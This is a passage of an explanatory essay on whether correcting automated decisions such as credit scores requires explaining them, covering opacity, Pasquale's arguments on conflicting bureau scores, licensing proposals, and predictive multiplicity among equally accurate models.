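# Explanation and contestability of automated decisions: why correcting a classifier's outcomes requires its reasons

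## What does it mean to contest a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes, such as "will repay" and "will default". Lenders, employers, welfare agencies and parole boards use classifiers to help decide what happens to people. To contest such a decision is to challenge it as wrong, so that somebody reviews or reverses it. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale and others argue that nobody can correct these decisions without first being able to explain why they were made. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "explain" and "correct" mean, and scholars use both words in several ways.

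### From past cases to a decision

A developer builds a classifier from past cases, such as a lender's old loans. Each loan has a list of features (income, existing debts, years in the current job) and a label, the outcome the lender later observed. A learning algorithm uses these training examples to search for a formula that turns features into a score. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness in machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the method of least squares as a simple case. If y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default, and r(x) is the score of a person with features x, the algorithm picks the formula that minimizes the sum of (r(x) − y)² over all the past loans.

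With unlimited data, the best score by this measure would be the share of people with exactly these features who repay. But the number of feature combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so most applicants have few or no exact matches in a lender's limited data, and the algorithm has to extrapolate from people who are merely similar. The score is therefore an estimate, and a different way of extrapolating can yield a different score.

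The lender turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and approving the applicants who score above it. A threshold of 0.50 makes sense if lending to someone who defaults costs the lender as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. If a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, approving an applicant whose chance of repayment is p has the lower expected cost only when 4(1 − p) < p, which means p must be above 0.80. The training data cannot determine where the threshold should be. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call the choice an ethical one, because whoever makes it accepts in advance that some decisions will be mistaken.

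A hypothetical applicant asks two lenders for the same loan. Lender A's model puts her chance of repaying at 0.46, and lender B's puts it at 0.58. Both use a threshold of 0.50, so A rejects her and B accepts her.

Lender A's decision could be wrong in more than one sense. In the terms of Freiesleben and colleagues, it is normatively incorrect if she would have repaid. "Normatively" here means judged by the lender's own principle of lending to people who will repay, and one can object to that principle too. The decision is epistemically incorrect if the true odds of repayment for people with her features are above lender A's threshold, for example if 55 in every 100 of them repay. She might be one of the other 45, in which case lender A misjudged the odds but still avoided a loss. Lender A will have trouble finding out whether it was wrong, because it can't observe repayment on a loan it didn't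 make.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

The applicant will probably not know how lender A arrived at 0.46. This is usually called opacity, and it has several causes. Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate them in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapting a scheme from Jenna Burrell.

One cause is secrecy. People may not know that a scoring model exists, particularly when the company behind it sells scores to other businesses and never deals with consumers. Or they may know about the model but be unable to see how it works. Companies defend this secrecy by saying that it protects trade secrets and prevents gaming, in which applicants who know the rules manipulate their inputs. Both worries can be genuine, but Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn against taking them at face value, since the same secrecy can hide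 bias or careless design. They also use "gaming" only for behaviour that wins people outcomes they do not merit, which excludes an applicant who learns that card debt matters and pays hers off, because she has become more eligible.

Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle. Even if Lender A published its source code, the applicant might learn nothing from it, because reading code takes training, and even a trained reader may not understand it.

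A model can also be too complex to understand, with rules so numerous and interdependent that even someone who inspects them can't follow them. Selbst and Barocas call this inscrutability. A rough test is whether a person could work through the model in their head and predict its output. This is easy if every extra thousand in income adds the same amount to the score. It gets hard when extra income raises the score up to a point, then lowers it, then makes it jump, and this pattern changes with a few hundred other features.

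*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) restates Burrell's point that secrecy, missing expertise and complexity should be kept apart because they call for different remedies. A disclosure order can end secrecy and a hired expert can make up for missing training, but neither makes a complex model simple. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) holds that building explanations into a system can help with missing expertise and complexity, while deliberate secrecy is harder to solve and sometimes nobody wants it solved. Complexity can also serve as an excuse. Cofone and Strandburg think people overstate it, since a lender can describe its training data and main design choices however complex the resulting model is.

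Selbst and Barocas identify another difficulty, which remains even when all these obstacles are gone. If lender A's model were a short, published formula that lowered the score of anyone who applied late at night, an applicant could understand the formula fully and still not know why the hour should matter. Selbst and Barocas call such a model nonintuitive, and argue that finding out why it has the rules it does requires looking into how its makers developed it.

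### Explaining a decision, a model or a model's origins

A request for an explanation can concern a single decision or the whole model. The applicant may ask why she got 0.46, and the answer might be that her card balance lowered the score more than anything else. *Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) calls such explanations local and contrasts them with global explanations, which describe the model as a whole, such as how card balances affect scores across all applicants. Researchers have devised many methods for computing both kinds from a finished model, but the results may misdescribe the model.

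Neither kind explains the late-night rule. That requires an explanation of the learning phase, which *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) describes as covering the algorithm's goal, the origin and quality of the training data, and how the model came to weight features that seem unimportant. Perhaps lender A once advertised on late-night television to people in financial trouble, and its old loans from those hours went badly. The pattern would then be real in the data but a poor guide to whether an applicant who works night shifts will repay.

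Even the developer may be unable to give this last kind of account. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who distinguishes two kinds of opacity. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why a model produces a given output from a given input. Training opacity means that they cannot say how the training data led to the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings). Training opacity is common because learning algorithms are very sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order in which the examples arrive. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes much the same distinction between "prediction opacity" and "learning opacity". It observes that a research field had grown up around prediction opacity, while the sources of learning opacity still lacked a thorough conceptual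 analysis.

Explanations also differ by audience. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) holds that explaining something means giving an audience the information it needs to reach a justified understanding, and that what it needs depends on its aims and abilities. An engineer repairing lender A's model and an applicant deciding whether to complain need different information. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts a distinction between explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. Lender A could fully explain the 0.46, to the satisfaction of both the engineer and the applicant, without justifying its decision.

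### Contesting, recourse and justification

The information a person needs depends on how they want to use it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) use this to distinguish three purposes that writers on the subject often conflate.

They use "justification" to mean the defence of the system as a whole, for everyone it might affect. It covers whether the model is reliable, whether it rests on legitimate considerations, and whether it works about as well for one group as for another. Developers and decision makers are responsible for answering these questions, but experts have to work out the answers, since one can hardly expect a loan applicant to validate a statistical model.

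Recourse concerns the next decision. For example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have led to an interview, then looks for an internship. The applicant accepts the rejection as correct, and the applicant and the decision-maker cooperate.

Contesting concerns a decision already made, and it sets the person against the institution. She suspects an error and has to find it herself, and the institution may prefer that she doesn't. Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that a decision subject (the person whom the decision concerns) can use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. "Revoked" here also covers a review, a correction or a rerun. They chose the word "information" because it covers more than explanations. If lender A disclosed that its model is highly uncertain about this applicant, that would strengthen her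 case without telling her why she scored 0.46. For simplicity, they also assume that no human takes part in the decision. If a loan officer had the final say, the applicant would also need to know what the officer did with the score.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contesting in a similar way. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would probably default, and tries to change both that fact and the decision. She pays off her card, becomes a better risk and gets the loan. An applicant who contests the decision claims that she would have repaid all along, so only the decision needs to change. Confusing the two can do harm. If lender A advises her to pay off a balance she cleared last year, the advice is useless to her and she has good grounds to complain.

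Justifying the system does not settle her case either, because a model that is right about 95 applicants in 100 may still be wrong about her. A model may also be right about her even if nobody should be using it.

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how much evidence the applicant needs. She meets the triggering standard if her information is enough to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Suppose she has a payslip that proves lender A recorded her income wrongly. That should get her a review, but it gets her the loan only if the correct income lifts her score above 0.50, which she cannot work out from the payslip. Huang and Grote base their own definition on the triggering standard, so evidence suffices if it shows a serious possibility of error, and the surrounding practice or legal framework determines what counts as serious. This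 standard is modest, since a lender can grant the review and still confirm the rejection. But it depends on decent records, because, as *Record Sufficiency* points out, one cannot contest a rule or an input that nobody wrote down.

Other writers give contestability a wider scope. Huang and Grote contrast their account with that of Kars Alfrink and colleagues, in which contestability secures the possibility of human intervention to protect people against unaccountable and illegitimate decision-making as well as error. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) reserves "appeal" for a challenge to a system's output and uses "contestability" for openness to intervention throughout the system's life, starting with its design. Her example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal of 2018. The government had introduced a self-learning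 model to identify likely fraudsters, and thousands of applicants were falsely accused and could not effectively respond because they could not learn enough about their own cases. Contestability in the narrow sense would have helped a parent fight an accusation, while the broader kind would also have let people question, early on, whether to build such a model.

Huang and Grote prefer the narrow definition because defending a system to a whole population may require very different information than challenging one decision does. That seems right for someone who has been rejected. But under this definition, a parent can win a challenge while the model continues to flag other families.

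### What "correcting" can mean

Corrections, too, can be made to the record, the individual decision or the model. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, a first-time buyer whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its system shows too high a ratio of debt to income. The high ratio might come from a clerical error, outdated figures or a wrong formula. They recommend that the bank check the record with her directly, correct it and run the application again.

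The rerun matters because correcting a record does not guarantee a different decision. If lender A corrects our applicant's income and her score rises from 0.46 to 0.49, she is still refused the loan, whereas a score of 0.53 would get it approved. A decision can also change when the record and model stay the same. For example, a loan officer can override the score after seeing a signed contract for a better job, which the model does not take into account.

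Correcting the model means changing the rule that produces the scores, for example by repairing the training data, dropping a feature or retraining. This changes the results of people who never complained, and it may not help the person who did. If lender A retrains in the spring without rerunning old applications, she remains rejected. Aisha's bank could make the opposite mistake. If the formula was wrong and a clerk corrects only her ratio by hand, she gets a fair hearing, but the formula will still miscalculate the next applicant's ratio.

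Some of these need reasons more than others. Aisha needs to see her file, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model. The loan officer with the job contract needs one fact about one applicant. But anyone who wants lender A's model to stop marking down people who apply at night must at least discover that it does so. They will probably also want to know where the pattern came from, so they can judge whether it should be kept.

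## Why does Pasquale want conflicting scores explained?

Lenders A and B are invented, but American credit scoring regularly produces the same kind of disagreement. Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep nationwide files on how people have handled their debts. Lenders buy reports and scores from these credit bureaus. The scores usually run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk of default. One person can have a file at all three bureaus, and the three scores often differ.

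In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) use these differences as evidence against secret scoring. They cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points across the three bureaus. They write that gaps this large suggest a substantial proportion of the assessments are arbitrary, unless the bureaus have different, undisclosed aims. If two bureaus are both predicting whether a woman will pay her debts, and one scores her at 600 and the other at 660, it is hard to see how both can be right. She can't find out which is wrong because the bureaus guard their formulas as trade secrets.

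They add the story of a homeowner who followed a website's instructions for demanding proof of who owned his mortgage and allegedly lost 40 points as a result. But they grant that anyone can dismiss a single case as an outlier, so much of their argument has to depend on the 29% figure.

### Where the 29% comes from

Citron and Pasquale take the figure from a 2006 law review article by Carolyn Carter and colleagues. It almost certainly comes from an earlier study by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, and a trade association of companies that resell bureau data. The numbers match those in the federation's *Millions of Americans Jeopardized by Inaccurate Credit Scores* (2002), which announced the study's results. In the summer of 2002, the researchers compared the scores in 502,623 files. The highest and lowest scores were at least 50 points apart in 29% of the files and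 at least 100 points apart in 4%. The average gap was 41 points, on a scale that then ran from about 400 to 800. The data were 12 years old when Citron and Pasquale used them.

The researchers also looked for the reasons for these differences by examining 51 of the files in detail. In 78% of them, a credit card or similar account in good standing was missing from at least one bureau's record, and in 33% a mortgage with no late payments was missing. In 43%, the bureaus disagreed about how often the person had been 30 days late on the same account. The researchers warned that 51 files are too few to generalize from. Still, their findings suggest a possibility that Citron and Pasquale don't address when they infer arbitrariness. Bureaus with the same aim could apply the same sensible formula and still produce different scores because each has a different record of the person. Citron and Pasquale's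 own paper contains some evidence of this. According to a 2006 magazine article quoted in a footnote, about 70% of the dispersion in scores remained after the bureaus adopted a common scoring system called VantageScore.

Conflicting scores can still be arbitrary for the borrower even though each bureau may have calculated its score correctly from its own file, because the outcome depends on which bureau the lender happens to ask. The Consumer Federation estimated that someone with a $150,000 mortgage who wrongly fell below the usual cutoff of 620 would pay about $124,000 more in interest over 30 years. It also estimated that, among borrowers near the cutoff with conflicting scores, the inaccuracies would help about as many as they harmed. Its director, Stephen Brobeck, still objected that the allocation of credit should not be a lottery.

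### What newer data show

Most of the recent evidence comes from a commercial dispute. American mortgage lenders have traditionally bought reports from all three credit bureaus and used the middle score, but some in the industry want to switch to a single report, which would be cheaper. The bureaus sell the reports, so they have an interest in showing that the differences between the scores matter, while lenders have an interest in showing that they don't.

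In *Fixing What Isn't Broken* (2025), a paper that Equifax paid for, former Equifax economist Amy Crews Cutts argues for three credit reports. She finds that the bureaus' scores differed by an average of 29 points on mortgages that lenders granted, and by more for people with lower scores. That average is down from 41 points in 2002, but it leaves out everyone whom lenders turned down, and those people probably had larger gaps. Cutts also explains that the files differ because no law requires lenders to report their loans to all three bureaus, or to any of them, so a car loan that the borrower always paid on time may appear in one file and not in another.

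A larger study, by the modelling firm Andrew Davidson & Co. (2026), used data from all three bureaus to represent 245 million consumers. It found that 18% of them had at least one score 20 or more points away from their middle score, and 7% had one at least 40 points away. The 29% from 2002 instead concerned the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If those two scores are 50 points apart, at least one must be 25 or more points from the middle score, so at most 18% of consumers in the new data can have had a 50-point gap. Disagreement therefore seems to have shrunk since 2002, though the comparison is rough because the formula, the scale and the population have all changed.

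The firm used one formula throughout, VantageScore 4.0. In *Less Data, More Risk?*, an article for Equifax, Hannah-Olson (2026) explains that this formula works identically at every bureau, so any gap between a person's scores must come from the underlying data. Equifax is not a neutral source, but the inference is sound and consistent with the 2002 evidence from the 51 files.

Lenders may charge different prices for similar scores. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *Chart of the Week* used nearly 105,000 mortgage applications from the first half of 2025 to simulate a lender that picks one of the available scores at random. About two-thirds of the random scores fell in the same price band as the score lenders would normally use, and about 90% fell within one band of it. Roughly as many borrowers moved up a band as down, and the association concluded that single reports would have little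 effect on credit risk or on revenue from the charges tied to these bands. That may well be true of the totals, but about a third of applicants would face a different price band depending on the draw, which Brobeck called a lottery. Andrew Davidson & Co. put the difference between neighbouring bands at $3,000 to $5,000 over the life of a $350,000 loan with a 10% down payment.

There is also evidence from changing the formula while keeping the same bureau. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to replace one scoring model with another in a panel built on Equifax files. *Methodology Update* (Haughwout, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the borrowers' scores changed by less than 20 points, so about half changed by 20 or more. Of the people the old model scored below 620, some 85% stayed below 620 under the new one. The formula was not the only difference, because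 the newer model also uses rent and utility payments. The economists regard the change as minor for tracking national debt, but it could matter to a borrower among the other 15%, whose scores crossed the 620 line.

The disagreement between scores that troubled Citron and Pasquale still exists, and incomplete and inconsistent records explain at least part of it. This supports their argument by showing how much one can learn by asking why scores conflict, but it also weakens their argument because researchers found this explanation without anyone publishing a formula.

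### The argument in steps

Citron and Pasquale never lay out their reasoning as a formal argument. One way to reconstruct it is:

1. Two scorers give the same person very different scores, or two lenders reach opposite decisions about her.
2. The conflict shows that something differs between them, but not what.
3. The difference may lie in the recorded data, in the thing each model predicts, in the threshold, or in the pattern each model has learned.
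4. Each of these calls for a different correction, and a correction in the wrong place leaves the problem where it was.
5. So nobody can choose the right correction without finding out where the difference lies.
6. As long as scorers keep their data and methods secret, neither the person nor a regulator can find out.
7. So scorers must explain their scores before anyone can reliably correct them.

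The conflict in step 1 and the secrecy in step 6 come directly from *The Scored Society*. Citron and Pasquale write that neither the people credit bureaus score nor regulators can fully understand, challenge or audit the process. They come close to step 7 when they say that society should not accept predictions "without understanding how they came about", and again when they call opening the black box, to individuals or to experts acting for them, the key to letting people challenge a score. The claim that nobody can *correct* a score without an explanation is stronger than their claims about *challenging* one, and it comes from the reconstruction.

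The fourfold list in step 3 does too, although Citron and Pasquale allow for one of its items when they mention undisclosed aims. They divide scoring into four stages, in which a firm gathers data, calculates the score and passes it on, and then somebody uses it to decide. They want people to have different rights at each stage, which rests on much the same idea as step 4.

Pasquale returned to the subject in two books, *The Black Box Society* (2015) and *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). Citron and Pasquale refer readers to the first, then forthcoming, for a fuller account of how public and private bodies hide their decisions. The second proposes four laws, the last of which requires robots and AI systems to indicate who created, controls and owns them, as quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Humanizing Automation*. Pasquale also presents it as a law of attribution in an interview,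 Futures Podcast's *New Laws of Robotics w/ Frank Pasquale*. A rejected applicant needs to know whose model scored her before she can complain, but knowing who owns it doesn't explain why she got 0.46.

### Four reasons why A and B might disagree

Lender A gave our applicant 0.46 and lender B gave her 0.58. Suppose first that the lenders bought their reports from different bureaus, and that A's report shows a late payment she never made. Then she should get the entry corrected and have A run the application again, though her score may not change. In a nationally representative study of credit reports, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that 20% of consumers disputed errors and got at least one report changed, but in many cases the change had no effect on the score.

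The records could also differ without either containing an error. Perhaps B's report includes a car loan that she paid off on time and A's doesn't. Both scores may then be accurate: 46 in 100 people with files like hers at A repay, and 58 in 100 people with files like hers at B do. She has no false entry to dispute, but it would help if A also consulted the other bureau. In 2002 the Consumer Federation recommended requiring lenders to do roughly this whenever they reject someone based on one bureau's report.

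Alternatively, the lenders might have identical records but predict different things. Suppose A counts a loan as a default once the borrower falls three months behind, while B counts only loans that it has to write off. If 12 in every 100 people like the applicant fall that far behind and later catch up, 0.46 and 0.58 can again both be right, and neither model needs repair. She might still argue that A's definition is too strict for someone who would eventually pay in full, but she would then be disputing lending policy.

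The threshold can't explain this particular conflict, since both lenders use 0.50. If both had scored her at 0.58 and A had required 0.80, because defaults cost it four times as much as lost customers, the threshold would have been the whole explanation. To dispute her record or ask for a new model would then be a waste of time. She could only argue that A is too cautious, or borrow from B. (Thresholds can't explain gaps between the bureaus' scores either, because the bureaus only supply the numbers. But a lender's cutoff at 620 can turn a gap of ten points into a refusal.)

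Finally, everything else might be the same, but A's model has learned to lower the scores of people who apply late at night. Every entry in her file is true, so if she disputed the record, A would simply confirm that it is accurate. If the pattern is a bad one, the remedy is to remove the feature or retrain the model, then rerun her application. Two models can also learn different patterns from equally good data, with no obvious fault in either.

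The example supports step 4, since a remedy for one of these problems usually doesn't fix the others. It also supports step 5, but that step requires less than it seems to. To find the cause of the difference, somebody could feed lender B's record of the applicant into lender A's model. If the score rises from 0.46 to 0.57, the record accounts for most of the gap. If it stays at 0.46, the cause is probably what the model predicts or has learned. A person can run this test without understanding the model, provided the lenders cooperate. Andrew Davidson & Co. did something similar on a large scale when it applied one formula to three sets of records.

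But knowing that the difference comes from the learned pattern doesn't tell anyone what to do about it. Somebody still has to find the late-night rule and judge it, so here the argument does require explaining the model, and arguably its origins too.

A conflict may not always need correcting. If every lender used A's model, the conflict would disappear, but our applicant would get no loan anywhere. Citron and Pasquale cite Amar Bhidé's complaint that the nationwide credit score flattened the varied judgements of local loan officers, and that converging methods of assessment then failed together in the financial crisis. Criticizing credit scoring for both disagreement and uniformity is consistent. A conflict is a reason to look for a mistake, but scorers who agree may all be making the same one, so their agreement is only weak evidence that there is no mistake.

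### What Citron and Pasquale proposed in 2014

Citron and Pasquale propose roles for both regulators and the people being scored. They want the FTC to have access to the data, source code and programmers' notes behind credit scores, so that its technologists can test for bias and arbitrariness. The technologists would run expected and unexpected hypothetical cases through the system, normally twice a year, and more often for scorers that had already caused trouble. The FTC would then publish an assessment of the harms and suggest ways to reduce them. They also want licences and audits for scoring in sensitive areas such as employment, insurance and health care.

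Individuals would get the right to inspect and correct their data and to learn who supplied it. Scorers would also have to keep an audit trail, a tamper-proof record of the correlations and inferences behind each prediction. A person could then dispute a wrong inference, such as a rule that treats night-shift workers as bad risks, as well as a wrong fact, such as inaccurate data about her card. Where a company has a good claim to secrecy, a court could order the parties to keep the details confidential, or neutral experts could read the trail on the person's behalf, so the person need not always receive the explanation herself.

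An audit trail's usefulness depends on how much it explains. The Consumer Federation examined 1,704 credit reports in 2002 and found that nearly 70% gave reasons such as "serious delinquency" or a collection without identifying the account responsible. Citron and Pasquale make the same complaint about the short lists of "key factors" that US law requires. Someone told they have "too many revolving accounts" doesn't learn how much those accounts mattered. For complex models, even a complete and accurate log of the calculation may mean nothing to a reader.

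Citron and Pasquale also propose interactive modelling, which would let people test how changes to their credit history would affect their score. They imagine a woman with a bill 30 days overdue. She could take out an expensive payday loan and pay now, or work overtime and pay in 40 days. If the software shows that her score would drop by 100 points once the bill is 60 days overdue, she has a strong reason to borrow, but if it would drop by only five, she doesn't. They take as their example a Canadian immigration website where applicants could test how a degree or better French would affect their eligibility. Scorers may not know how next month's formula will work, but Citron and Pasquale suggest that they could easily run the calculations on old versions of the software.

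As described, the tool mainly serves recourse, because the woman accepts the formula as it is and is planning what to do next. It could also support a challenge if she used it to show that she was denied the loan because of an irrelevant detail. Later writers on what-if queries have used the idea this way.

The industry replies that people would game a public formula. Citron and Pasquale concede that if everyone knew four credit accounts was the ideal number, people desperate for a loan would make sure they had four, and the number would lose its predictive value. But they think most signals of creditworthiness are hard to fake, and they see no adequate evidence that gaming would be a serious problem. Even if it were, that would not justify keeping the formula from the FTC or from experts bound to secrecy.

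### "Too complex to understand"

All these proposals assume that somebody can understand a scoring system once they see it. Pasquale addressed the objection that nobody can in a January 2016 post for the London School of Economics' Media Policy Project blog. Some defenders of algorithmic decisions hold that machine learning is as hard to explain as human thought. They argue that we can't trace a score to its causes any more than we can trace a person's decision to eat a slice of cake to a set of synapses.

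Pasquale suspects that this is often an excuse for avoiding regulation, and compares it to an old argument about government benefits. Conservative justices on the US Supreme Court had held that the state could grant a benefit on the condition that it could end at any time without explanation, so the recipient had to take the "bitter" with the "sweet". In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), as Pasquale tells it, the Court abandoned this reasoning and required at least some explanation and process before the state could take the benefit away. Pasquale thinks we should be equally suspicious of firms that offer instant automated decisions on condition that nobody regulates them.

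This is an analogy, not a legal precedent for lenders. The case concerned the government, and Citron and Pasquale had accepted in 2014 that credit bureaus are not state actors under US law. A bank that refuses a loan also takes away nothing the applicant already had. The same moral point still applies to lenders, whose convenience does not cancel an applicant's claim to a reason.

Pasquale concedes that some models may be beyond human understanding, but argues that regulators can still do three things. They can inspect the input data and, for example, keep health records out of credit scores. They can restrict where firms use such models, perhaps by denying certain licences or government privileges to a bank that can't give customers a narrative account of its decisions. And they can prohibit outcomes that fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

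For some errors, this undermines the claim that explanation has to come first. Aisha's bank could correct a clerical error in her file without understanding its model. A regulator can find that a lender rejects far more women than men, and order it to change its results, without knowing how the lender's model produces them. So not every correction requires an explanation, if "explanation" means an account of how the model computes its scores.

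Unlike the other two controls, the restriction on uses keeps the demand for an explanation. A bank that can't give one loses a privilege, but that doesn't correct anyone's score. The other two controls also have limits in our applicant's case. An inspector might see that A's model uses the hour of the application and not realize that it matters. Pasquale admits that proxies, harmless-looking features that stand in for sensitive ones, can frustrate this kind of check. Statistics about groups may show that A rejects too many night-shift workers, if anyone thinks to count them, but they can't show whether this night-shift worker should have had a loan.

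The narrower argument that remains is that someone needs to know at least roughly what a model has learned before they can correct it or decide what it means for one person.

### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

In later work with the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, Pasquale calls for reasons to be given earlier. Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, propose that the law presume high-risk models to be unlawful until their developers show otherwise. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, develop this into a licensing scheme. Before selling a high-risk model, a company would have to show that the model meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. A public authority would evaluate the company's statement of justification, and the public could see the statement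 or a summary of it.

Malgieri and Pasquale favor licensing AI systems before release mainly because regulators who wait for harm act late, with fewer resources than the companies they supervise. By then, even a justified intervention can hurt people. For example, Italy's data protection authority banned the companion chatbot Replika in early 2023, after users had grown attached to it. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but the ban caused distress, and they argue that a check before release would have avoided the dilemma. They acknowledge that licensing may look unworkable when so many firms use AI, and suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices. Some requirements might apply only once a system affects more than a million people.

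This would appeal to our applicant because she would no longer have to discover the late-night rule by herself. Lender A would have to defend the rule to an authority before the model scored anyone, and if A couldn't say why the hour should count, it might not get its licence. In Huang and Grote's terms this is justification, a defence of the system as a whole. It can't replace contesting, because an examiner can't catch a false entry in a file that doesn't exist yet. The requirement of correctability at least provides for the mistakes a licensed system will still make, which someone will have to be able to correct.

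Licences also would not prevent the conflicting scores that started the argument. Lenders A and B could submit their models to the same authority, pass the same accuracy test, and still give the same woman scores of 0.46 and 0.58.

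## Why do equally accurate models disagree about one person?

Accuracy is an average, so two models can each be right about 75 applicants in 100 and still be wrong about different people. An authority that only counts mistakes can't tell them apart. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person. It can happen even when developers use the same records and try to predict the same thing, so better record-keeping would not get rid of it.

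### How one set of data yields many models

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 data points. Suppose these are past loans, and that each borrower either has or lacks a credit card and a car loan, with 25 borrowers in each of the four combinations. Everyone with exactly one of the two repaid, and everyone else defaulted. A linear classifier gives points for each feature, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. No linear classifier gets all four groups right. The best ones get three right, and there are four ways to do that, each wrong about a different group. All four models are 75% accurate, so the data give no reason to prefer one, yet any two disagree about 50 of the 100 borrowers.

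Developers often make this kind of choice without noticing. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish choices that developers make for a reason, choices that follow convention, and arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. Many learning algorithms start from random settings, which the seed number fixes, and improve them step by step. A different seed can lead to a different model of about the same quality.

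In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neural networks for each of 20 combinations of medical image collection and network design, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. The 50 networks disagreed on 1.2% of the blood cell images in the most stable combination and on 50% of the breast ultrasounds in the least stable, which had only 546 training images.

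Lockfisch and colleagues also tested whether some of the 50 networks were really better than others. By their main test, which is lenient, almost none was distinguishably worse than the best. A stricter test, which compares two networks image by image, often separated the best from most of the others, but never from all of them. Even so, a developer would have had trouble picking the best network in advance, because networks that did well on the validation images, which developers use to choose between models, often did worse on the test images.

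### Rashomon sets, ambiguity and discrepancy

The statistician Leo Breiman described the problem in 2001 and named it after *Rashomon*, a 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Researchers now use the term Rashomon set for all the models whose accuracy is within some small tolerance of the best. Breiman argued that if several models fit the data equally well but suggest different explanations of how the data arose, nobody should take one model's explanation as the truth. Marx and colleagues focused instead on the people who receive the predictions.

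Marx and colleagues define two measures over this set, both relative to the model the developer would normally deploy. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one other model in the set gives the opposite prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer switched to one other model in the set. In the loan example, ambiguity is 100%, because every borrower's result depends on the choice of model, and discrepancy is 50%.

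The maximum discrepancy falls as models become more accurate. When two models make opposite yes-or-no predictions about someone, exactly one of them is wrong, so there can't be more conflicts than the two models' combined mistakes. If the deployed model has error rate R and the tolerance is ε, discrepancy is at most 2R + ε. The loan example reaches this limit, with 25 + 25 = 50 conflicts.

Both measures also work for scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts the people whose score changes by at least a chosen amount. A move from 0.46 to 0.58 counts if that amount is 0.10, but not if it is 0.15. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for a single person, the conflict ratio, which is the share of models whose decision about that person differs from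 the majority's. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly.

### How many people it affects

Much of the evidence comes from criminal justice. Marx and colleagues and Frohnapfel and colleagues both trained models on data about US defendants whom courts had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Singh and Castillo built possible replacements for RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019 (*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, 2026). The table shows how often the models in each study did not all make the same prediction.

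| Prediction | Models compared | Cases without unanimity | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, COMPAS data | All linear classifiers within 1% of the best accuracy | 44% | Marx and colleagues |
| Reoffending, COMPAS data | 500 retrained decision trees | 48% | Frohnapfel and colleagues |
| Reoffending, COMPAS data | Over 2 million decision trees | 52% | Frohnapfel and colleagues |
| Reoffending, Catalan prisons | 78 scoring systems | About 30% | Singh and Castillo |
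| Blood cell type | 50 neural networks | 1.2% | Lockfisch and colleagues |
| Breast ultrasound diagnosis | 50 neural networks | 50% | Lockfisch and colleagues |

These percentages depend on how many models the researchers compared, because adding a model can create a conflict but never remove one. They also make disagreement between any two models seem more common than it is. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found that replacing one model with another could change at most about 17% of predictions, although 44% of people had a prediction that at least one such replacement would change. In Catalonia, two randomly chosen models agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time.

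The Catalan models agreed this often even though they weighted the features quite differently. They made largely the same mistakes and disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have increased agreement. Every model had to lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation and have similar error rates for different groups, which rules out many models that would qualify on accuracy alone.

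A lender that checked its model only by changing the random seed would probably underestimate how often equally accurate models disagree. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which half the cases had outcomes set by a coin toss. When they trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 cases, the models mostly agreed even about the cases with random outcomes. Disagreement among just 200 models, each trained on a different random sample of those 8,000 cases, gave a much better estimate of how many cases were random. However, the experiment allowed a tolerance of ten percentage points in accuracy, which is a loose standard for "equally accurate".

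### What a 13 to 7 split implies

Suppose lender A retrains its model 20 times, each time with a new seed and a new random sample of its old loans. Of the 20 models, 13 reject our applicant and 7 accept her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a split sets a minimum for how often lender A's training procedure misclassifies her.

Given her features, the epistemically correct decision is either to accept her or to reject her. If it is to reject, every accepting model is wrong, and if it is to accept, every rejecting model is wrong. So the probability that a randomly drawn model is wrong about her is at least

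min(share of models that accept, share of models that reject).

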